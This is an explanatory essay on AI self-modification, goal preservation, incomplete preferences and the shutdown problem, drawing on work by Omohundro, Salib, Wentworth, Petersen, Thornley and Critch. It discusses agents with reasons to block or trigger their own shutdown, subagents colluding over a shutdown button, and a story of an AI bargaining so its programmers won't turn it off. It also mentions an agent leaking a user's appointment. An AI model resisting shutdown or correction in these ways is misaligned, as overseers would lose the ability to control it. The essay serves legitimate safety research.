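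An agent that chooses one action at a time has to act on what it expects its other choices to be, and this can leave it worse off. Suppose someone asks an agent to press a red or green button, erases its memory of the choice, and then asks again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its other choice is red, it will press red, although pressing green twice pays more. Such an agent would benefit from modifying itself to plan both choices together.

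In their most realistic proof, Demski and colleagues rule out such failures by assumption. The agent doesn't know what its other actions will be, only that they will come from the same decision procedure. But each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one observation, and the agent must be able to judge an action's value before finding it. Demski and colleagues compare this ability to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

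*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) suggests that a system that makes estimates and revises them in response to new arguments could plausibly trust itself too. Today's self-improving agents mostly rely on tests, so Löb's theorem doesn't stop them from accepting a successor, but they don't get the certainty that a proof would provide.

### When the agent's concepts change

A utility function assigns value to things in the agent's model of the world. If the agent learns a better model, the new model may not contain those things. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in 2011 and argued that agents need a well-defined procedure for resolving it.

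Hibbard's agents learn a model first and then match the terms in their utility function to parts of it. For example, a function might return 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent has to find something in its model that fits the description of John Smith, and something that counts as his health. If nothing fits, the agent fails or keeps looking. Several things may fit, and the match may change as the agent learns. A proof that the agent never rewrites its function does not rule out such a change, because the function's meaning can change while its wording stays the same.

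With several objectives, such a change can alter what the agent gives up. Suppose the assistant loses a point of caution for every ten files it deletes without asking, and the company moves to a storage system that keeps every old version. An update gains five points of task success by hiding 100 files from their owners. If hiding a file counts as deleting it, the update loses ten points of caution and fails under equal weights. If only permanent loss counts, it loses none and passes. The old function doesn't determine which reading is right, because deleting a file in the old storage system always both hid it from its owner and permanently destroyed it.

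### Could an agent refuse to improve itself?

Everitt and colleagues let the agent choose its next utility function exactly, which nobody can do when training a neural network. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that AI systems would face the same difficulty with their successors. Omohundro expects concern for their goals to make systems careful about how they improve themselves, but Salib thinks it would give most of them good reason not to improve themselves at all.

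Suppose an AI that makes paper clips trains a more capable successor. If each gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, the two will compete for metal. Giving them a single shared objective doesn't solve the problem, because an AI may not learn the goal that its training rewarded. The first AI may value bending wire, since bending earned it rewards. The successor may discover that casting paper clips is more efficient and come to value casting. The successor would then make more paper clips but fail by the first AI's goal. To pass on its actual goal, the first AI would have to find that goal among billions of parameters and interpret it.

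Salib also considers safer ways for an AI to improve itself. It could make exact copies, but if it values the metal that it bends itself, each copy becomes a rival. It could run on faster hardware, but building that hardware might give people time to notice, and a much faster system might develop different priorities. Editing its own weights instead of building a separate successor would not help, because the edited version would want to keep whatever goals it ended up with. Salib doubts that an AI could stop just before its values changed unless it could already interpret its own parameters.

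The outcome therefore depends on the order in which an AI gains three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the risk, and aligning its successors with its own goals. Salib thinks recognizing the risk is the easiest and alignment the hardest. If so, and if the decision were left to AIs, progress would pause at roughly human level until they had solved alignment. The most dangerous orders are those with alignment before recognition of the risk, because the AI would then never pause and would pass on its goals even if people had never intended them.

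An agent may still do better by building a successor that might not share its goal. Suppose it expects to achieve 100 units of its goal alone, 300 if it builds a successor that shares the goal, and none if the successor doesn't share it. It should build the successor if the chance of a shared goal is above one third. If a rival's successor would otherwise leave it with only 30 units, a chance above 10% is enough. Salib recognizes that such competition could push AIs to improve themselves, but expects AIs to cooperate to avoid this more easily than people can.

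Developers may also train the successor regardless of what the current model would prefer. Many self-modifications are much smaller than training a new model. An agent that edits its instructions can keep the old version, so it has less to lose from a mistake if someone can still restore that version.

### When changing a goal serves the present goal

Omohundro lists three exceptions to goal preservation. A utility function might refer to itself, for example by assigning value to its own stored number being zero. Storing the function might take so much memory that the agent deletes parts it doesn't expect to need. The third and more important exception, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, is that an agent might change its goals to influence others, for example by adding a desire for revenge to deter attackers.

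Miller and colleagues apply the same idea to promises. In an example with invented figures, Alice can treat an agent well, which gives it 10 units of utility, or badly, which gives it 0. The agent promises her a reward for treating it well, but giving the reward would lower its utility by 3. Once Alice has treated it well, the agent gets 7 if it keeps the promise and 10 if it doesn't, so she expects it to break the promise and treats it badly. If the agent visibly changes its utility function to include a penalty of 5 for breaking promises, breaking this one gives it only 5. Alice can then trust the agent and treat it well, and it ends up with 7 instead of 0 by its original utility function.

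The change makes sense only if it helps as measured by the old utility function, the agent cares how others treat it, and those others can observe at least part of its utility function. An agent much more powerful than everyone else would have no reason to make the change. An agent might also keep its promise without changing its goals. Demski and colleagues study agents that follow updateless decision theory, which means they do what they would have wanted to commit to in advance. Such an agent would pay Alice anyway, although she would still need some way to know it would.

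A surrogate goal uses the same approach to make threats less harmful. Suppose a criminal might threaten to destroy users' files unless the assistant pays. The assistant could add a goal of protecting one worthless file, and value that file so highly that the criminal threatens it instead. If the criminal carries out the threat, users lose nothing. But the criminal has to believe that the new goal is real and find the worthless file at least as good a target as the users' files. The assistant also must not become more willing to pay, because that would encourage more threats.

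Bargaining with others can change how much weight an agent gives each of its competing objectives. In a story by Miller and colleagues, an AI that values only paper clips starts giving its programmers' desires equal weight so that they won't turn it off. Later it divides the weight equally among paper clips, its programmers and humanity. When it becomes powerful enough to return to its first goal, it no longer wants to, and it searches its own code for anything that might change it back.

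Miller and colleagues suggest that in a very competitive environment, agents might give up almost all of their original goals in this way. The result would resemble Gandhi's gradual loss of pacifism, but the cause would be different. A realistic agent would foresee the whole series of changes and judge it by its original utility function, but might still accept it if it could not survive otherwise.

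### Do trained systems have a utility function?

These arguments assume that the agent has a utility function and uses it to evaluate changes. Trained systems may not work this way. Salib describes an agent that learned to open chests in a simulated environment, where each chest required a key. The agent received rewards only for opening chests, but training always included more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When researchers put the agent in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, although it needed only half of them.

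If that agent preserved its goals, they might not match its training reward, which counted only chests. The agent behaved as if keys mattered too. Salib gives several reasons to expect such mismatches in capable systems. Many goals earn similar rewards during training, and training reinforces whichever one the system happens to pursue first. Simple goals are also easier to plan around, just as people find it easier to plan breakfast than to plan how many descendants they will have.

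A trained system may also have no single goal. The SEABench agent that revealed Alice's appointment had only added an instruction about family trips, without choosing a new utility function. Goal preservation cannot prevent such a change if the agent never compares what the change would lead to with what it valued before.

Omohundro's reply would be that capable systems will come to fit the model. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, using up money and time without getting anywhere by its own standards. Competitors have an incentive to exploit such inconsistencies, and a self-improving agent has an incentive to remove them before anyone does. (An agent that leaves some options unranked is a different case, because it need not have circular preferences.)

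This gives an inconsistent agent a reason to become more consistent, if it can find the problem and fix it without giving up too much. That reason doesn't determine which consistent goals the agent will end up with. The Memphis traveller could remove the circle by reversing any one of its three preferences. Each choice puts a different city first, and the traveller would then have reason to keep whichever ranking it chose.

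## Would an agent with unresolved conflicts rewrite itself to settle them?

An agent with circular preferences has a reason to change them. An agent whose preferences are incomplete, leaving some options unranked, may also have a reason to change them, even if they aren't circular. If it accepts only Pareto improvements, it might do better by its own standards by changing itself to rank those options.

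### A committee in which every member has a veto

Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, compares such an agent to a committee that must agree unanimously to any change. In one example, one of two members wants pepperoni on a pizza and the other wants mushrooms. The committee will swap a plain pizza for one with either topping, and swap that for one with both. But it won't swap pepperoni for mushrooms or the reverse, because one member always objects. In the assistant's case, the members would be task success, truthfulness and caution.

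Nobody can exploit this committee in the usual way, by leading it in a circle and charging it for every step, because it follows the strict Pareto rule and so can never return to where it started.

Wentworth also points out the converse, that some committee will reproduce any preferences over finitely many options if those preferences contain no cycles. The smallest number of members needed is the order dimension of the preferences. The pizza example needs two, because a single member would have to rank pepperoni against mushrooms or treat them as equal.

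The same rule makes the committee's choices depend on its starting point. Wentworth thinks financial markets work similarly. Traders accept only deals that don't make them worse off, so what the market as a whole will accept depends on how earlier deals distributed wealth among them.

### Why the members might sign a contract

Four years later, Wentworth had come to think that such a committee wastes opportunities. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that it would rewrite its own rules to stop doing so. In their main example, John and David share a pizza and value the toppings as follows:

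| Topping | Value to David | Value to John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Suppose they have a mushroom pizza and can get pepperoni only by swapping for anchovy first. John vetoes the swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David would veto the swap from anchovy to pepperoni. If each gave up that one veto, they would get the pepperoni pizza and both gain a point.

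The two swaps may not come up equally often. Suppose that over 100 evenings, they can swap mushroom for anchovy 20 times and anchovy for pepperoni 60 times, always on different evenings. If both gave up their vetoes completely, David would gain 40 points from the first kind of swap and lose 60 from the second. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making the contract partly random. If David gives up the veto on a randomly chosen third of those 60 evenings, they have 20 more evenings of pepperoni, 20 fewer of mushroom, and as many of anchovy as before. Each gains 20 points.

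Wentworth and Lorell argue that a contract like this is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and cannot rank a third against either, as in the assistant's table, where the incumbent is better than candidate B and neither is ranked against candidate C. If an agent's preferences contain no such case, a utility function can represent them. They conclude that an agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to keep modifying itself until it acts as if it had a utility function.

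They call their argument a sketch and point out some weaknesses. John and David ignore the future when they vote on a swap but consider it when they sign the contract. This difference would make sense if a designer or a training process set the rules in advance for an agent that doesn't plan ahead. John and David also have to agree on how often each swap will come up.

### Two changes that the agent would refuse separately

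The same thing can happen when an agent modifies itself. Suppose an agent has two objectives, X and Y, and expects one proposed change. There is a 50% chance that it will be the "X change", which raises X by three points and lowers Y by one. Otherwise it will be the "Y change", which raises Y by three points and lowers X by one. Before it knows which will arrive, the agent can choose among four policies:

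| Policy | Expected change in X | Expected change in Y |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 |
| Accept only the X change | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Accept only the Y change | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Accept either | +1 | +1 |

Both changes are trade-offs, so an agent that applies the strict Pareto rule to each as it arrives will refuse both. But on average, a policy of accepting either change does better on each objective than a policy of refusing both. If the agent instead uses the rule to compare policies in advance, it will therefore replace the rule with one that accepts either change.

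After making this commitment, the agent acts as if it had assigned weights to X and Y. If X has weight w and Y has weight 1 − w, the X change raises the weighted sum when w is above 1/4, and the Y change raises it when w is below 3/4. Any w between 1/4 and 3/4 leads to the same decisions, so the commitment settles the exchange rate between X and Y only within a range.

Other commitments can narrow the range. Suppose the agent also expects changes that raise one objective by 2 points and lower the other by 1.5, with each objective equally likely to be the one that gains. Accepting all of these changes raises each objective by an average of 0.25 points per change, but it requires w to be between 3/7 and 4/7 (about 43% and 57%). An agent may end up with nearly exact weights if it faces many different trade-offs, but it can leave most exchange rates open if it faces few. If it can also choose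 between policies at random, every policy on the Pareto front maximizes some weighted sum, by the earlier argument about convex sets.

### Should an agent judge the policy or the result?

The average gain of one point on both objectives never happens, because either change lowers one objective. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, examines a similar case. A shopper can't say whether giving up two oranges for four apples, or two apples for four oranges, would be worthwhile. A coin toss will decide which trade the shopper makes. On average, the shopper gains one apple and one orange, but doesn't prefer the result of either trade to keeping the original fruit.

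Lederman calls the principle behind this objection Negative Dominance. Under this principle, one gamble can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. This is uncontroversial when a person can rank every outcome, but when some outcomes are unranked, it conflicts with judging gambles by their averages. Under some natural assumptions, it also conflicts with Independence, a standard axiom of decision theory. By Independence, if you prefer one gamble to another, you should also prefer a 50% chance of the first to a 50% chance of the second, as long as the remaining 50% gives you the same thing in both cases.

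Lederman shows that a theory can consistently keep Negative Dominance if it weakens Independence. An agent that followed this theory would not prefer accepting either change to refusing both. Turning down the commitment therefore isn't simply an error on the agent's part.

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, use the conflict to argue against leaving options unranked. Suppose an artist's life and a banker's life are unranked, and remain so if the artist's life gets slightly better. A coin toss will decide the lives of two people under one of these plans:

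- **Different lives.** One person becomes an artist and the other a banker, and the coin decides which is which.
- **Same life.** On heads, both become artists with the slightly better life. On tails, both become bankers.

Both plans give each person a 50% chance of being a banker, but the artist's life is better under the second, so the second plan is better for each person. Yet none of its outcomes is better than any outcome of the first, because switching between them always replaces someone's life as an artist with life as a banker, or the reverse. The conflict would disappear if we could rank the two lives.

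Tarsney and colleagues think that people who still want to leave some options unranked should probably give up Negative Dominance. Giving it up is especially natural if "unranked" means that it is indeterminate which complete ranking is correct. In the example with X and Y, committing to accept either change raises the weighted sum by w × 1 + (1 − w) × 1 = 1 on average, whatever the weights. Engineers can therefore agree to the commitment without settling the weights first.

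The dispute matters most when there will be only one proposal. With two independent proposals, the chance of getting one of each kind is 50%, and that would raise both objectives by two points. Negative Dominance then no longer rules out preferring the commitment, because one of its possible outcomes is better than the status quo. With 20 proposals, the chance that either objective ends up below its starting level is about 1%.

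### When is the commitment available?

Which commitment works depends on how often each kind of change arises. If 90% of proposals are X changes, accepting everything raises X by 2.6 points on average but lowers Y by 0.6. The agent could instead use a partly random rule, as in John and David's contract, and accept every Y change but only a fifth of the X changes. X then rises by 0.44 on average and Y by 0.12. But if no Y changes ever arise, no commitment can make up for the losses on Y, and the agent has no reason of this kind to settle the trade-off.

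An agent could also get most of the benefit without accepting any trade-offs. It could save the proposals and accept them in pairs, one of each kind, so that each pair raises both objectives by two points and neither score ever falls. Over 20 proposals, it would gain an average of about 16.5 points on each objective, compared with 20 if it accepted each change immediately. This works only if the changes remain available and still help when combined.

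A commitment made in advance must also hold when the change arrives. An agent that values only X has a reason to break its promise when it faces the Y change. An agent with incomplete preferences has no such reason, because it doesn't prefer refusing the change to accepting it. To keep its promise, it only has to stop refusing unranked changes by default.

### Planning ahead without ranking everything

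Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, develops this idea into a reply to Wentworth and Lorell. Petersen proposes a choice rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality, which compares whole plans. In slightly simplified form, it works like this:

1. List the available plans, including what each would do in every later situation.
2. Rule out any plan that is worse than another on the list.
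3. Pick any of the remaining plans.
4. At later choices, don't switch to a plan that was worse than another available plan at an earlier stage.

Suppose John and David start with a mushroom pizza and know they can swap it for anchovy, then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. The rule excludes keeping the mushroom pizza because pepperoni is better for both. It permits stopping at anchovy or going on to pepperoni. They therefore avoid the waste without ranking anchovy against pepperoni.

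Petersen proves that an agent using this rule never ends up with a plan that is worse, by its own preferences, than another it could have chosen. The proofs cover several ways of planning ahead, and some allow for uncertainty about future events. So an agent can have incomplete preferences without passing up a plan it prefers to the one it follows. Wentworth and Lorell's argument applies to a committee that votes on one swap at a time and keeps what it has by default, but an agent with incomplete preferences doesn't have to choose that way.

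However, avoiding waste does not prevent value drift. In the example with X and Y, Petersen's rule excludes only the policy of refusing both changes. The agent may accept only X changes, because no other policy is better on both objectives. After 40 proposals, X would be 60 points higher on average and Y 20 points lower. If Y were caution, the engineers would still need a floor or some other limit on its decline.

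### Does the agent end up with a complete ranking anyway?

An agent that starts with incomplete preferences might gradually come to choose as if it ranked every option. Petersen calls this "trammelling" and argues that it does not happen when the agent knows which choices lie ahead. Suppose a mule cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water and sets off towards the hay. We can now predict that it will eat the hay, but this doesn't show that it prefers hay, because it might have gone to the water instead and might do so next time.

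Unexpected options can create some trammelling. Suppose an agent turns down an improved version of a thorough assistant in favour of a brief one, then discovers it can swap the brief one for the original thorough version. It can't rank the brief assistant against the original thorough one, but it must refuse the swap because it would end up with something worse than the improved version it turned down.

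Petersen proves a limit on this effect for cases without chance events. Suppose the options fall into groups, such as thorough and brief assistants, and the agent can rank any two options within a group but none across groups. The agent may have to settle some comparisons between groups as new options appear, but however many appear, each group keeps at least one option that the agent never has to rank against those from the other groups.

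In the comments on Petersen's article, Wentworth objects that this definition of trammelling misses what matters. If an agent chooses a plan at the start and follows it, it behaves as though it had a complete ranking that favours that plan. It matters little that the agent could have chosen a different plan. Petersen replies that no complete ranking correctly predicts what the agent would do across different sets of options. For example, it might choose the brief assistant over the thorough one today and do the opposite when offered the same choice again.

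I think both are right about different questions. Petersen shows that the agent's preferences can stay incomplete. But a company may run one assistant for years, and its users are affected by the plan the assistant actually follows. If that plan consistently gives up caution for speed, it doesn't help them that the assistant would have found a different plan equally acceptable.

### Leaving a gap on purpose

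Some researchers want agents to have incomplete preferences because such agents could be easier to switch off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes the shutdown problem as designing agents that people can safely turn off, that neither block nor cause their own shutdown, and that otherwise pursue their goals effectively.

It is hard to keep an agent indifferent to when it is shut down if it has a complete ranking of outcomes. Suppose an assistant regards shutting down today after ten tasks as exactly as good as running until tomorrow and finishing twenty. If it could finish twenty-one by tomorrow, it would prefer to keep running and would have a reason to stop people from turning it off. Being able to finish eleven today would instead give it a reason to get itself turned off. But if it cannot rank the two original outcomes,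 a small improvement to either one need not make it prefer that one.

Elliott Thornley proposed using such gaps to solve the problem. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024) describes a version in which an agent has preferences only between runs of the same length. For example, it prefers a good short run to a bad short run, but has no preference between any short run and any long one. No single utility function can represent these preferences.

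In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Cullen and colleagues trained agents to behave this way in gridworlds, simple games in which an agent moves around a grid. The agents collect coins and can step on a button that makes the game longer. The researchers used a reward that encourages agents to vary the length of their games, then measured the agents' neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is highest when the agent is equally likely to choose each possible length. Usefulness depends on how many coins the agent collects relative to the maximum possible in a game of that length.

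An agent that chooses randomly between lengths might still interfere with the button, so Thornley's proposal adds requirements for choices under uncertainty. As Petersen explains, the aim is for the agent not to care whether an early shutdown becomes more or less likely. It would then have no reason to give up even a little to influence the button.

Wentworth and Lorell's argument directly threatens this design. The agent is like a committee in which one member cares only about runs that end early and the other only about runs that continue. They might agree to cause a shutdown when it greatly benefits the first member and to prevent one when that greatly benefits the second. Both would gain on average, but the agent would be interfering with the shutdown button.

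Petersen thinks such collusion would be a serious obstacle for an agent made of separate subagents, but points out that a single agent can also have incomplete preferences. A later self-modification could still remove the gap in those preferences. Engineers who rely on the gap should therefore test each candidate for it, because ordinary tests of usefulness wouldn't reveal the change. For example, they could check whether the candidate gives up coins to press the button or to avoid pressing it.

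### When the objectives belong to people who disagree

So far, we have assumed that everyone agrees on how likely each change is. If the objectives belong to people with different beliefs, those people can also gain by betting against each other. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows that the best agreements between such people shift the weights over time.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates this with a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets 30 points of utility from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always splits the cake in half, each gets 20 points. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

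A robot whose weights stay fixed after it sees the cake cannot give both Alice and Bob an expected 27 points. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot always splits the cake. It gives Bob the whole cake if her weight is lower, and gives it to Alice if her weight is higher. At exactly one third or two thirds, the robot is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it all to one person, but the other person still cannot expect more than 20 points. Alice and Bob would therefore both want to replace a robot that weights them equally before they see the cake.

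Critch proves that a Pareto-optimal policy must use each person's own beliefs to judge what is good for that person. It must also update each person's weight as follows, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1:

new weight = old weight × the probability that the person gave to what happened

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice thinks the chance of rain is 0.8 while Bob thinks it is 0.4. If it rains, the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.8 to 0.5 × 0.4, or 2 to 1. If it stays dry, the ratio becomes 0.5 × 0.2 to 0.5 × 0.6, or 1 to 3.

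This follows from a weighted sum with fixed weights. Before anyone knows the weather, the best policy maximizes Alice's weight times her expected utility plus Bob's weight times his. Each expected utility averages over rain and no rain using that person's own probabilities. Once it rains, only the rain part of the sum matters, and it multiplies Alice's utility by her probability of rain, 0.8, and Bob's by his, 0.4. In the case Harsanyi's theorem covers, they make the same forecast, so these numbers are equal and the relative weights don't change.

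Both people have a reason to agree to the arrangement because each expects to benefit from it. Alice's share of the weight will be two thirds if it rains and one quarter if it doesn't. She thinks the chance of rain is 80%, so she expects an average share of 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/4, or about 58%. Bob also expects about 58% by his own forecast, though they can't both be right.

### Is this value drift or the agreed result?

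If Alice and Bob agreed to the policy, they intended the robot's weights to shift towards Alice after the rain. The robot is still following the plan it started with, and going back to equal weights would break the agreement. Someone who compared the weights before and after the rain might still think that the robot's values had drifted towards Alice's.

The people involved can check whether the robot has followed the agreement by keeping a record of the original weights, the forecasts and what happened, then recalculating what the weights should be. If Alice's weight should be two thirds after one rainy day but is actually 90%, something else has changed.

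The agreed result can still be harsh. If the same forecasts and weather recur for ten days, the ratio becomes 1,024 to 1, and the robot will hardly consider Bob's interests. If he once gives zero probability to something that then happens, his weight falls to zero permanently. Better forecasts are a good reason to trust Alice about the weather, but they don't make her interests more important. She and Bob could agree on a minimum weight for each person, though both would expect to benefit less, by their own forecasts.

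Critch also sets out several limits on the result, which assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In practice, Bob might change his forecast after learning what Alice has seen, and they might trade information for influence over the robot. They might also misreport their beliefs to get a better deal. Pareto optimality doesn't make an agreement fair, since a policy that serves only Alice can be Pareto-optimal. Bob would reject such a policy if he could do better without a shared robot.

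The theorem doesn't justify shifting the weights of an assistant whose objectives all come from engineers with the same beliefs, because those engineers have no differing forecasts to bet on. If an assistant that balances task success against caution starts giving caution less weight because few users have complained about lost files, the engineers would have to decide whether the lack of complaints was a good reason for the change.
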